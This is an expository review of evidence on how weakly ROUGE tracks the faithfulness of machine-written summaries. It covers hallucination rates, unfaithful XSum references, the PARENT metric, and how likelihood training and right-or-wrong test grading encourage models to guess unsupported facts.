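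Three annotators, who had practised in two pilot studies, read each pair of article and summary. They highlighted any words that the article didn't support, and had strict instructions to ignore the general quality of the summary. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in common. This rule favours the systems, because a summary passes if two annotators find an error and the third misses it.

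| System | ROUGE-1 | Hallucinated | Faithful | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 30.0 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| TCONVS2S | 30.9 | 78.5% | 21.5% | 17.7% |
| TRANS2S | 32.3 | 79.3% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| BERTS2S | 38.4 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 9.5% |

Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic. Annotators searched Wikipedia and Google to check whether the unfaithful summaries were true anyway. Summaries that were unfaithful but true made up only 7.8% of BERTS2S's output and between 2.6% and 5.4% of the other systems', so accepting true additions would not have improved the results much.

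The last column comes from a separate task, in which annotators saw only the summary and marked words that made it incoherent. PTGEN produced incoherent sentences almost twice as often as TRANS2S, but more of PTGEN's summaries were faithful.

### What a correlation of 0.2 means

Maynez and colleagues compared the annotators' verdicts with several automatic scores using Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they don't tend to rise or fall together. They published the values without signs, which are presumably positive for the metrics and negative for the two writing faults.

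| Measure | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by the article | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| Incoherence | 0.067 | 0.082 |
| Repetition | 0.064 | 0.075 |

A correlation of 0.197 is too weak to settle whether any particular summary is faithful. To see how weak, suppose that faithfulness is a yes-or-no label, that a share *p* of summaries are faithful, and that the chance of being faithful rises in a straight line with a summary's ROUGE rank *u*, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Then

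*P*(faithful | *u*) = *p* + *r* √(12*p*(1 − *p*)) (*u* − ½),

where *r* is the correlation. Across the four systems *p* is about 0.235, so the chance of being faithful rises from 9% for the summary with the lowest ROUGE-1 score to 38% for the one with the highest. Even the top-scoring summary is more likely than not to contain a hallucination. The real relationship may not be a straight line, but no plausible curve would make a high score reassuring here.

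We can also imagine picking one faithful and one unfaithful summary at random. The faithful one has the higher score with probability

½ + *r* / √(12*p*(1 − *p*)),

which is 63% for ROUGE-1 and 79% for entailment. A coin would get 50%.

Still, the correlation isn't zero. If ROUGE and faithfulness were unrelated, a sample of 2,000 independent summaries would seldom produce a correlation above 0.05. Summaries of the same article are not independent, but even 500 independent ones would seldom produce a correlation above 0.09. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, therefore overstate the result when they write that the study showed ROUGE scores "do not correlate with faithfulness". Maynez and colleagues call the correlation "very weak". Katwe and colleagues also put the share of hallucinated summaries at over 30%, when it was over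 70%. They are right that a summary can score well and be unfaithful, but a correlation too weak to help judge one summary can still matter when researchers average over hundreds.

### How copying creates a link

Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, made the same comparison on XSum and CNN/DailyMail. The reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail are bullet-point highlights of news articles and reuse much of the articles' wording. Only 12% of the words in these summaries are missing from the article, compared with 39% in XSum.

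How much a system copies depends on its training data. The pointer-generator, which Maynez and colleagues call PTGEN, copied about 70% of its sentences from the article when trained on CNN/DailyMail, either whole or as an unbroken part of a longer sentence, and none when trained on XSum. Durmus and colleagues discarded the copied sentences, which are very likely to be faithful, and had crowdworkers filter out nonsense. Crowdworkers then judged the faithfulness of a sample of the remaining sentences.

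| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, average share of "faithful" votes | 70% | 40% |
| BERTSUM, average share of "faithful" votes | 95% | 61% |
| Sentences used for the correlations | 748 | 286 |
| Correlation of faithfulness with ROUGE-1 | 0.149 | 0.058 |
| Correlation with ROUGE-2 | 0.164 | 0.068 |
| Correlation with ROUGE-L | 0.134 | 0.040 |

Both systems were much less faithful when they had learned to paraphrase. ROUGE correlated weakly with faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail, but the correlation was no longer statistically significant on XSum. However, 286 sentences are too few to rule out a weak correlation. The 95% interval for ROUGE-1 on XSum runs from about −0.06 to 0.17, which includes the value for CNN/DailyMail.

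Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.197 between ROUGE and faithfulness on XSum itself, so the two can still correlate when summaries are abstractive. The results may differ partly because Durmus and colleagues first filtered out nonsensical sentences. Such sentences probably tend to have low ROUGE scores and to be unfaithful, so removing them would weaken the correlation. Crowdworkers also agreed less about faithfulness on XSum, and noisy labels make any correlation look smaller.

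Copying can explain why the link should be stronger on CNN/DailyMail. A copied sentence is nearly always faithful. If the reference also reuses the article's words, a copied sentence will share more words with it than a free paraphrase would. Copying then raises ROUGE and faithfulness together, even though ROUGE never looks at the article. If copying were the only connection between the two and the relationships were linear, their correlation would be

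*r*(ROUGE, faithfulness) = *r*(ROUGE, copying) × *r*(copying, faithfulness).

For example, two moderate correlations of 0.4 would multiply to 0.16, which is about the correlation Durmus and colleagues found on CNN/DailyMail. They excluded sentences copied in full, but the remaining sentences still varied a great deal in how much of their wording came from the source.

In XSum, where references use more new words, the first factor should be smaller and could be negative. Katwe and colleagues, for example, tested a version of BART trained on CNN/DailyMail. It took about 97% of its words from the article on both datasets, but its ROUGE-1 score was 39.3 on 50 CNN/DailyMail articles and 20.3 on 50 XSum articles. Pegasus, trained on XSum, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 19.7 on CNN/DailyMail and 48.3 on XSum. Copying at the same rate therefore went with a good score on one dataset and a poor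 one on the other, though the two models also write summaries of different lengths and nobody checked their faithfulness.

A system can copy from an article and still produce an unfaithful summary if it joins fragments from different places. Durmus and colleagues print a summary saying that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898", which the article gives as her date of birth.

The link between ROUGE and faithfulness can weaken when a summary matches the reference on unsupported content, like the year 2016 in the mayoral example. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of 200 hospital stays by two language models with 70 billion parameters each. Another language model split these summaries and the physicians' references into small facts, looked for each fact in the patient's notes, and checked whether the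 other summary contained it. For both models, ROUGE-L was more closely related to agreement on facts missing from the notes than to agreement on facts found there. A higher score was therefore poor evidence that a model had summarised the notes well. However, the labels came from a language model, and a fact missing from the notes may still be true, since physicians know things they haven't written down.

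### Ranking systems

Researchers mostly use ROUGE to compare systems, and the evidence for that use differs from the evidence for judging individual summaries. Averaging scores over many articles cancels out much of the luck in individual scores, so a metric that is a poor guide to one summary could still rank systems roughly correctly.

Fabbri and colleagues tested this on CNN/DailyMail with 17 sets of system summaries of 100 articles. They ranked the sets by their average ROUGE scores, computed against 11 references per article, and by the experts' average ratings for consistency. Kendall's tau compares the two rankings pair by pair. If they agree about *C* pairs and disagree about *D*,

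τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*),

so the share of pairs on which they agree is (1 + τ)/2.

| Measure | τ with consistency | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-3 | 0.71 | 85% |
| Length of copied passages | 0.65 | 82% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.59 | 79% |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.53 | 76% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 57% |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.04 | 52% |
| Share of new word pairs | −0.54 | 23% |

ROUGE-1 does much better here than the correlations for single summaries suggest. Katwe and colleagues cite this study as evidence that these metrics correlate poorly with faithfulness, which is fair for ROUGE-L and BERTScore's F1 but not for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-3.

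Fabbri and colleagues did not expect such a strong correlation, and suggest that it arises because most of the systems copied heavily from the source. Their figures support this. The average length of the copied passages in a summary, which researchers can measure without a reference summary, predicted consistency better than ROUGE-1 did. Systems that used more word pairs not found in the source tended to be less consistent.

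The exact values of τ are not very reliable. With only 17 sets of summaries, anything below about 0.35 could easily be due to chance. Twelve of the 17 also had average consistency ratings between 4.8 and 5, and much of the ranking therefore depends on tiny differences.

Two systems can have almost the same ROUGE score and very different error rates. LEAD-3, which copies the first three sentences of the article, and an abstractive system called Improve-abs both scored about 39.9 on ROUGE-1. The experts rated LEAD-3's consistency at 4.98 and Improve-abs's at 3.27.

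*What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2020) found the same thing by counting errors in summaries of 150 CNN/DailyMail articles. The table shows six of the ten systems evaluated. An inaccuracy is a statement that misrepresents the article or adds false content.

| System | Method | ROUGE-1 | Inaccuracies | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Abstractive | 43.3 | 2 | 115 |
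| Lead-3 | Copies the first three sentences | 41.6 | 0 | 196 |
| Bottom-Up | Abstractive | 41.2 | 72 | 287 |
| Pointer-generator | Abstractive, can copy words | 38.9 | 14 | 286 |
| TextRank | Copies sentences it ranks as central | 33.8 | 0 | 309 |
| Basic sequence-to-sequence | Abstractive | 31.9 | 346 | 329 |

ROUGE does identify the best and worst of these abstractive systems. But TextRank, which makes no inaccurate statements, scores nearly as low as the worst one because it often copies the wrong sentences. Across these six systems, ROUGE-1 tracks omissions more closely than inaccuracies, as we would expect from a measure designed to estimate coverage.

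A system with a higher ROUGE score may even produce more misleading text. In *Truth or Error?*, Lux, Sappelli and Larson (2020) examined about 2,600 summary sentences from four systems. They found that 8% of BERTSUM's sentences were misleading, compared with 4% of the pointer-generator's. Yet BERTSUM has the higher ROUGE-1 score in SummEval, 41.6 against 39.2. BERTSUM also produced fewer malformed sentences (7% against 11%), so its errors would have been harder for a reader to notice.

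This seems to contradict Durmus and colleagues, who found BERTSUM far more faithful than the pointer-generator. Most of the gap they found arises because they left out copied sentences. If we add those back and count them all as faithful, the pointer-generator's rate rises from 70% to about 91%, while BERTSUM's rises only from 95% to 96%. The two studies' results still differ on which system is more faithful. Lux and colleagues had one person label most of the sentences, and their annotators agreed only moderately on the rest (a kappa of 0.44), so the question remains open.

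### When the two goals conflict

The results from Maynez and colleagues are mixed evidence on this question. BERTS2S had the best ROUGE score, by six points, and was also the most faithful of the four systems. The other three rank in exactly the opposite order on ROUGE-1 and faithfulness. The ROUGE-1 ranking matches the annotators' ranking on three of the six possible pairs and reverses it on the other three, so τ is zero. But the ROUGE differences among the three weaker systems were only one or two points and not statistically significant, so their order could be due to chance.

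Maynez and colleagues also tried choosing summaries for faithfulness. For each article, a program estimated the probability that the article entailed each of the four systems' summaries, and they kept the summary with the highest probability. In a second version, they first trained the program further on some of the annotators' verdicts and tested it on the rest. The first row below is the average of the four systems.

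| Which summary to use | ROUGE-1 | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four at random | 32.9 | 23.5% |
| Always BERTS2S's | 38.4 | 26.9% |
| The one with the highest entailment score | 35.9 | 31.5% |
| The same, after training on the annotations | 37.3 | 31.7% |

A developer who relied on ROUGE would always choose BERTS2S and get fewer faithful summaries than one who selected by entailment. Selecting by entailment raised both ROUGE and faithfulness compared with choosing at random. It lowered ROUGE only compared with BERTS2S, partly because it sometimes chose summaries from three systems with much lower scores. The extra training recovered more than half of the lost ROUGE points without reducing faithfulness. This suggests that high ROUGE and faithfulness are mostly compatible, but that aiming for one is an inefficient way to get the other.

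### Marking answers right or wrong

Researchers also use ROUGE to decide whether a model has answered a question correctly. The reference is then a known answer, often just a name or a year. There is usually no source document, so they are testing the answer's factuality rather than its faithfulness.

*Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that measures of word overlap correlated strongly with human ratings for short answers but not for long ones. The raters had to accept the reference answer as correct even if it was out of date, which helps any metric that relies on the reference.

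*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) tested a common rule that labels an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three people judged each of 200 answers by Mistral 7B, a small open model, to questions people had typed into Google. The breakdown below matches the published figures and counts refusals to answer as wrong.

| | People judged it wrong | People judged it right |
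|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 67 | 100 |
| ROUGE-L of 0.3 or more | 3 | 30 |

The rule flagged 67 of the 70 wrong answers, a recall of 0.96. But it also flagged 100 correct answers, so its precision was only 67/167, or 0.40. Janiak and colleagues write in one passage that ROUGE has high precision and misses many hallucinations, but their table and abstract show the opposite.

ROUGE's precision would be higher in an ordinary sample, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and a language-model judge, GPT-4o mini, disagreed. In a broader comparison on three sets of questions, which used the judge's labels instead of human ones, ROUGE's precision was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for a Llama model.

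The most common mistake was to fail a correct answer for being long. One question asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer was "1813". The model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", which has 12 words and scores 2/13, or 0.15. In general, if an answer of *L* words contains the whole reference of *n* words in the right order, its score is

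2*n* / (*L* + *n*).

A correct answer's ROUGE score falls below the 0.3 threshold once the answer is more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference. With a one-word reference, a correct answer of six words or more always fails. But "23 episodes" passes with a score of 0.5 when the correct answer is "24 episodes".

Such labels can make other research look better than it is. Hallucination detectors are tested on labelled answers, and many researchers have used ROUGE to label the answers. One simple detector uses perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to its own words. On Mistral's answers, the detector's chance of ranking a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one was 0.852 with ROUGE's labels and 0.584 with the judge's. Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% drop because they divide the difference by the lower score. Relative to the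 original 0.852, the drop is 31%, which still leaves the detector not far above chance.

Answer length explains much of the detectors' apparent success with ROUGE's labels. On the same answers, a detector that only counted words scored 0.934 with those labels, higher than perplexity, and 0.634 with the judge's labels. Wrong answers did tend to be longer, but ROUGE's labels greatly exaggerated the pattern.

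The fixed threshold causes part of the problem. When Janiak and colleagues used ROUGE to rank answers instead of passing or failing them, it was fairly good at separating the answers the judge labelled right from those it labelled wrong, scoring 0.83 for Mistral and 0.88 for Llama. BERTScore's figures were lower, at 0.73 and 0.77.

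## What if the reference summary is at fault?

ROUGE gives its highest score to an exact copy of the reference, so the reference serves as the ideal summary. But researchers took the references in the largest datasets from news websites, where nobody had written them for that purpose. Many contain details that the article doesn't support, or they read worse than the summaries scored against them.

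### Where the references came from

For the Document Understanding Conference, people wrote several references per document to test summarisation programs. This was expensive, so the conference's collections cover only a few hundred articles, too few to train a neural network. To build the larger XSum dataset, described in *What is this Article about?*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019) collected 226,711 archived BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. The code of a BBC page labels the introductory sentence, which the article's author usually writes, so a program could cut it out and store it as the reference. But readers see that sentence together with the article, so the journalist has no reason to repeat all its facts further down.

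The CNN/DailyMail dataset began as a reading comprehension test. Its makers paired news articles with their bullet-point highlights to produce over a million exercises (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016, *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*). Summarisation researchers later joined the bullet points together and used them as reference summaries.

### Unsupported details in XSum

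Annotators for Maynez and colleagues found that 76.9% of the BBC's own summary sentences contained something the article doesn't support. The figure for BERTS2S, the most faithful system tested, was slightly lower at 73.1%.

The journalists' errors, if they were errors, were mostly additions rather than distortions. Of the references, 73.1% added material that was not in the article, while only 7.4% distorted material from it, compared with 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries. Even some of the distortions may be harmless. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, a journalist who writes "President Obama" has gone beyond the text but is right. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the references were factual and did not check them. That is reasonable for most BBC introductions, and the support is missing largely because the dataset removes each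 article's first sentence to use as the reference summary.

ROUGE is a misleading signal of faithfulness even if the reference is at fault. A reference scores 100 against itself, yet about three in four XSum references fail the faithfulness test, so even a perfect score can't show that a summary is faithful. A system can also gain points by guessing what the journalist added. For example, inserting the unsupported "2016" into BERTS2S's mayoral summary would raise its ROUGE-1 score from 66.7 to 71.4.

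The guess doesn't even have to be a good one. Suppose that an extra word has probability *p* of matching a word in the reference. From the formula for F1, adding it raises the expected ROUGE-1 score whenever

*p* > F1 / 2.

If a summary has a ROUGE score of 38.4, BERTS2S's average, adding a word raises its expected score when the word has more than a 19% chance of matching the reference. A developer who cared only about ROUGE would therefore want the system to add a date even if it would be wrong three times out of four.

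Systems trained on such references can also learn to add details. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), training a small Llama model on clinicians' summaries nearly doubled its hallucinations, even as its fluency improved.

### Two good summaries with few words in common

An error-free reference is still only one of many possible summaries. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked people to summarise 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had drawn on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, and the researchers counted five people's choices for each. On average, 5.4 sentences per article were chosen by at least one person, but only 0.6 by at least three. All five people agreed on about three sentences across all 100 articles.

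In a second version of the task, the summary had to answer three given questions. At least three people now agreed on 1.4 sentences per article. Kryściński and colleagues conclude that summarisation without further instructions is "underconstrained". A system given only the article can't predict which of several reasonable summaries will be the reference.

People who agree on the content may still word it differently. Two participants answered the same three questions about the illuminated letters from Yankee Stadium. One wrote that they "were placed for auction at Sotheby's on Wednesday, but were not sold". The other wrote that the auction "failed to produce any bids". Both also gave the owner and the years the letters were in use. Counted by hand without stemming, their full summaries score 47.2 on ROUGE-1 against each other but only 17.1 on ROUGE-2. The 13 systems in the same study scored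 between 17 and 19 on ROUGE-2 against the CNN/DailyMail references, so a good human summary could have scored no better than any of them.

Some references contain text that isn't part of a summary. One CNN/DailyMail reference about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with "READ: Carrick and Man United team-mates enjoy second Christmas party", a link to another story. Kryściński and colleagues used simple patterns to search for links, placeholder text and stray web code, and found them in 0.5% of CNN/DailyMail's training examples and 4.2% of its test examples. Newsroom, a collection from 38 news outlets, had about 3% throughout. These are minimum figures for faulty references, because pattern matching can't detect an unsupported claim in a well-written sentence.

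Cleaning up the references would not fix ROUGE's other weaknesses. Kryściński and colleagues also read 200 abstractive summaries and found factual inconsistencies in 60. One turned a teacher who tackled a school gunman into the gunman. Even with a flawless reference, most of the words in that summary would still count toward its ROUGE score.

### When people prefer the machine's summary

By 2022, people preferred some systems' summaries to those of systems trained to imitate the references. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems. BRIO was trained on the references in CNN/DailyMail or XSum. T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarisation on both datasets. A version of GPT-3 was given only an article and a request to summarise it in one or three sentences.

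The researchers used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from spring 2022, recent enough that the systems were unlikely to have seen them in training. For each article, three people picked the best and worst summaries based on what they would want to read while browsing the web. The researchers computed ROUGE on 500 older articles from each dataset, which had reference summaries.

| System | Best summary, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Best summary, BBC | ROUGE-L, XSum |
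|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

People ranked GPT-3 first in both cases, but it scored lowest on ROUGE. The 20-point gap on XSum is far too large for the different articles to explain. T0 beat GPT-3 on ROUGE for every dataset T0 had trained on, but lost on a fourth dataset, Newsroom, which it had not trained on. This suggests that T0 gained its advantage by learning what each dataset's references look like.

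The preference for GPT-3 is less clear than it looks in the table. All three people chose its summary as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles. Its BBC summaries were also longer, at 28 words compared with 20 for the other two systems, so they could include more information. BRIO was at a further disadvantage on the BBC articles because it was trained on articles without their first sentence. When given complete articles, it failed obviously about 30% of the time. The researchers repaired or replaced the failed summaries, but some of the replacements contained factual errors.

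Participants in that study never saw a reference. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) had people rate the references as well as summaries from ten language models and two systems trained on the references. The study used 100 articles from each dataset. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each summary was faithful, yes or no, and rated its coherence and relevance on five-point scales. The last row below shows how closely ROUGE-L's ranking of the systems matched the workers' ranking, measured by Kendall's tau.

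| | CNN/DM: faithful | Coherent | Relevant | XSum: faithful | Coherent | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus, trained on references | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| GPT-3, trained to follow instructions | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| ROUGE-L's agreement with workers | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.72 | −0.27 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

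The references came last in every column. One CNN/DailyMail reference helps explain that dataset's low mark for coherence. It describes an expensive handbag but names the maker, Hermès, only in its last sentence and never connects it to the bag. In both datasets, ROUGE-L agreed best with people about the qualities that the references had. XSum's references are coherent but often unfaithful, and ROUGE-L ranked systems well by coherence and badly by faithfulness. With only 17 systems, the faithfulness correlation of −0.27 could differ from zero by chance, but it gives no evidence that ROUGE-L could identify the faithful systems.

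Zhang and colleagues then hired six freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words each, with three writers per article. Workers judged 93% of the freelancers' summaries faithful. When the researchers recomputed ROUGE-L for XSum with these summaries as references, its correlation with faithfulness became clearly positive. Better references helped, but it's uncertain which improvement mattered most, because the new references were also about twice as long as the BBC's, there were several per article, and the writers had seen the whole article, including its first sentence.

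### What a preference over the reference proves

People's preference for a model's summary doesn't show that the reference is less accurate, because raters can miss errors in polished or confident text. When Zhang and colleagues had people compare GPT-3's summaries with the freelancers', the two tied overall. But the raters' agreement was only 0.07, where 0 is chance. Individual raters consistently preferred one source or the other, so the tie came partly from averaging different tastes.

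The case against XSum's references is stronger because two groups of raters judged their faithfulness directly. Mechanical Turk workers rejected most of the references, even though such workers can be too lenient, as they were with the short stories in STORYSUMM. The trained annotators in the study by Maynez and colleagues were even stricter.

More recent comparisons suggest that models' advantage over human writers is mainly stylistic. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, evaluated five current language models on five datasets. Human references were still more informative and faithful, and people preferred the models' summaries mainly for their coherence and fluency. An evaluator who asked only which summary was better could easily have concluded that the models summarize better than people.

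Casola and colleagues found a smaller gap between human and machine summaries in 2025, when three students rated summaries of 48 documents without knowing who had written them. The human summaries averaged 4.48 out of 5 for consistency with the source, the same as Claude 3.5's. GPT-4o scored slightly higher (4.61), while two smaller models scored lower. These human summaries came from a collection with strict rules against adding information, so they are much harder to beat than BBC introductions.

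### Better references

The *GUMSum* (2023) collection of summaries covers 12 kinds of text, from news to video blogs. Its writers had to summarize each document in one sentence that could replace reading it. They could not add anything that wasn't in the text, even if they were fairly sure it was true, and had to avoid synonyms for the document's own words. For example, a summary of an online discussion refers to "Snyder's movie about Batman and Superman" because the text never gives the film's title.

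With these references, GPT-3 scored 31.1 on ROUGE-1 and BRIO scored 27.8, the reverse of their order on XSum. This matches the human preference for GPT-3 found in 2022, although BRIO had trained only on news and would have struggled with the other kinds of text anyway. A second human summary scored 38.9. People preferred the human-written summary 83% of the time, but it was usually about twice as long as GPT-3's. After further training on 165 GUMSum documents, BRIO rose to 37.3, so learning the references' style still raised the ROUGE score considerably. The ban on synonyms presumably helps ROUGE too, because it leaves fewer correct ways to write a summary.

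*Not too long do read* (2025) reports a similar result for research papers. Human summaries resembled other human summaries more than language models' summaries did, according to ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore. These scores don't show whether the people wrote better summaries or merely chose similar words.

The main obstacle to writing new references is cost. Zhang and colleagues paid $4 for a summary that took 12 to 15 minutes to write. At that rate, one new reference for each of XSum's 11,334 test articles would cost about $45,000, and three per article would cost about $136,000.

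Collecting several references per article makes the choice of any one writer matter less. But if a program keeps only the highest score, each extra reference gives a summary another chance to match an unsupported detail. Evidence is mixed on whether more references bring ROUGE closer to people's ratings. Casola and colleagues found that extra references helped for systems from 2017 to 2019, but made no difference or slightly weakened the match for newer language models. Kryściński and colleagues found that ROUGE-1's correlation with consistency fell from 0.08 with one reference to 0.03 with ten, though both figures are so close to zero that the change hardly matters.

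An easier fix is to discard the faulty references. If the 23.1% rate of faithful references holds across XSum, a strict filter would leave about 2,600 of its test articles. The remaining references may have other faults, as happened in a study of texts generated from tables.

### PARENT

*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) examines WikiBio, a dataset that pairs tables of facts about people with short descriptions. In the researchers' sample, 62% of the descriptions contained information missing from the table. When they kept only the other 38% as references, BLEU became worse at comparing similar systems. These references left out much of the table, so BLEU penalised systems for including correct facts.

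Their alternative, PARENT, uses the table as well as the reference. For each *n*-gram *g*, let *w*(*g*) be the share of its words that occur in the table. If *g* occurs *C<sub>s</sub>*(*g*) times in the output and *C<sub>r</sub>*(*g*) times in the reference, and *m*(*g*) is the smaller of the two, then

precision = Σ [*m*(*g*) + (*C<sub>s</sub>*(*g*) − *m*(*g*)) *w*(*g*)] / Σ *C<sub>s</sub>*(*g*),

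recall = Σ *m*(*g*) *w*(*g*) / Σ *C<sub>r</sub>*(*g*) *w*(*g*).

PARENT's precision counts words as correct if they match either the reference or the table. Its recall excludes parts of the reference that the table doesn't support, so leaving them out doesn't lower a system's score. PARENT averages these figures over runs of one to four words, combines recall with a measure of how much of the table the output covers, and computes an F-score.

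Dhingra and colleagues give the example of the drummer Michael Dahlquist. The reference says he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the band isn't in the table.

| End of the generated sentence | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| "a drummer" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

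BLEU ranks the false sentence first, and ROUGE ranks it above the most informative true one. Only PARENT ranks the three sentences sensibly.

The researchers tested the metric more widely by collecting 8,800 pairwise judgements from about 500 crowdworkers, who were told to treat any information that was not in the table as a fault. Across four types of system, PARENT's correlation with these judgements was 0.91 and ROUGE's was 0.52. Across 13 versions of a single system, the correlations were 0.76 and −0.59, so a developer who tuned that system by ROUGE would tend to pick a worse version. PARENT was much less reliable when comparing two individual texts, agreeing with people about which was better only 60% of the time.

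PARENT still partly rewards lucky guesses. Its recall ignores reference words that the source doesn't support, but its precision gives full credit for matching them. Dhingra and colleagues defend this by arguing that a system is very unlikely to produce "Silkworm" by itself. That is true of an obscure band's name, but GPT-TUNED produced "2016", and years, job titles and nationalities are fairly easy to guess.

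The method would also need a better test of support before it could work on news articles. A table contains few words, so a word in it is probably relevant, but an article contains hundreds, and a false claim can consist entirely of words from it. PARENT's word count would treat "London mayor Sadiq Khan" as fully supported because "London", "mayor", "Sadiq" and "Khan" all occur in the BBC's article.

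## How does training produce fluent errors?

A summariser that adds unsupported years and job titles has usually learned to do so in training. Developers have trained such systems on three main signals: the likelihood the model assigns to the words of a reference summary, the ROUGE scores of its own summaries, and people's approval of them. Training on likelihood or approval can improve a model's prose more than its accuracy, while training on ROUGE has sometimes made the prose worse.

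### Imitating references

In likelihood training, a model reads the source *x* and the reference up to some point, and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to minimise

*L* = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*y<sub>t</sub>* | *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *x*),

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is word number *t* of the reference. A word to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to this loss, and a word to which it gave ½ adds 0.69.

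The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the reference's next word. Suppose a model has reached "the 2016 London mayoral election for the" and gives "Conservatives", the reference's word, a probability of 0.6. The loss is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 goes to "Tories", a harmless synonym, or to "Labour", which is false. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, likewise criticize likelihood for not distinguishing between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym.

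Training to maximize likelihood does reward some use of the source. Without the article, a model might give "Goldsmith" a probability of one in 10,000, which would add 9.2 to the loss. But a model can predict "it has been announced" from BBC style alone, and the article can't help it predict details that the article lacks. About three in four XSum references contain such details, so a model can lower its loss by learning to guess them. Raising the probability of "2016" from 1% to 30% lowers the loss by 3.4, about as much as raising the probability of the right word from 50% to 100% in five choices between synonyms.

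Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) note in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* that a model's errors can build on each other, because during training it always continues the reference summary, but in use it continues its own words. Once a model has written "Former London", for instance, "mayor" is a likely next word whatever the article says.

### Common grammar and rare facts

Imitation would produce false statements even if all the training data were true, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show. Their proof is about base models and compares writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from errors. Half of the statements to classify are valid ones and half are random errors, and the model "accepts" a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. If *e* is the share of the model's own output that is false, and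 *c* is the share of statements it classifies wrongly, then

*e* ≥ 2*c* − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ.

*V* is the set of valid statements and *E* is the set of errors. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid statements to errors is small. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces statements it would classify as valid and how often those statements occur in real text. Likelihood training should keep δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its loss.

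Models should therefore make most of their errors where true statements are hard to tell from false ones. A model learns spelling and grammar from patterns in every sentence it trains on, but no pattern predicts a private person's birthday, which may appear only in an obituary.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text of the same kind will be about people whose birthdays weren't in the training data. A model that imitates such text will state unknown birthdays about as often, and will have to guess the dates. Kalai and colleagues conclude that base models should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) presents an earlier version of this argument.

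The 20% is approximate because the exact theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. The guaranteed error rate is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million.

This result is about facts a model has to remember. A summariser can look up a birthday in its source, so the theorem explains added false details better than it explains distortions of what an article says. The theorem also doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable, since a model could learn to answer "I don't know".

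### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage such replies. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none, guessing is always at least as good as admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this kind of grading. They propose to deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and to state the value of *t* in the question. An answer that has probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

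*p* − (1 − *p*) *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. When *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points (they write two, apparently by mistake).

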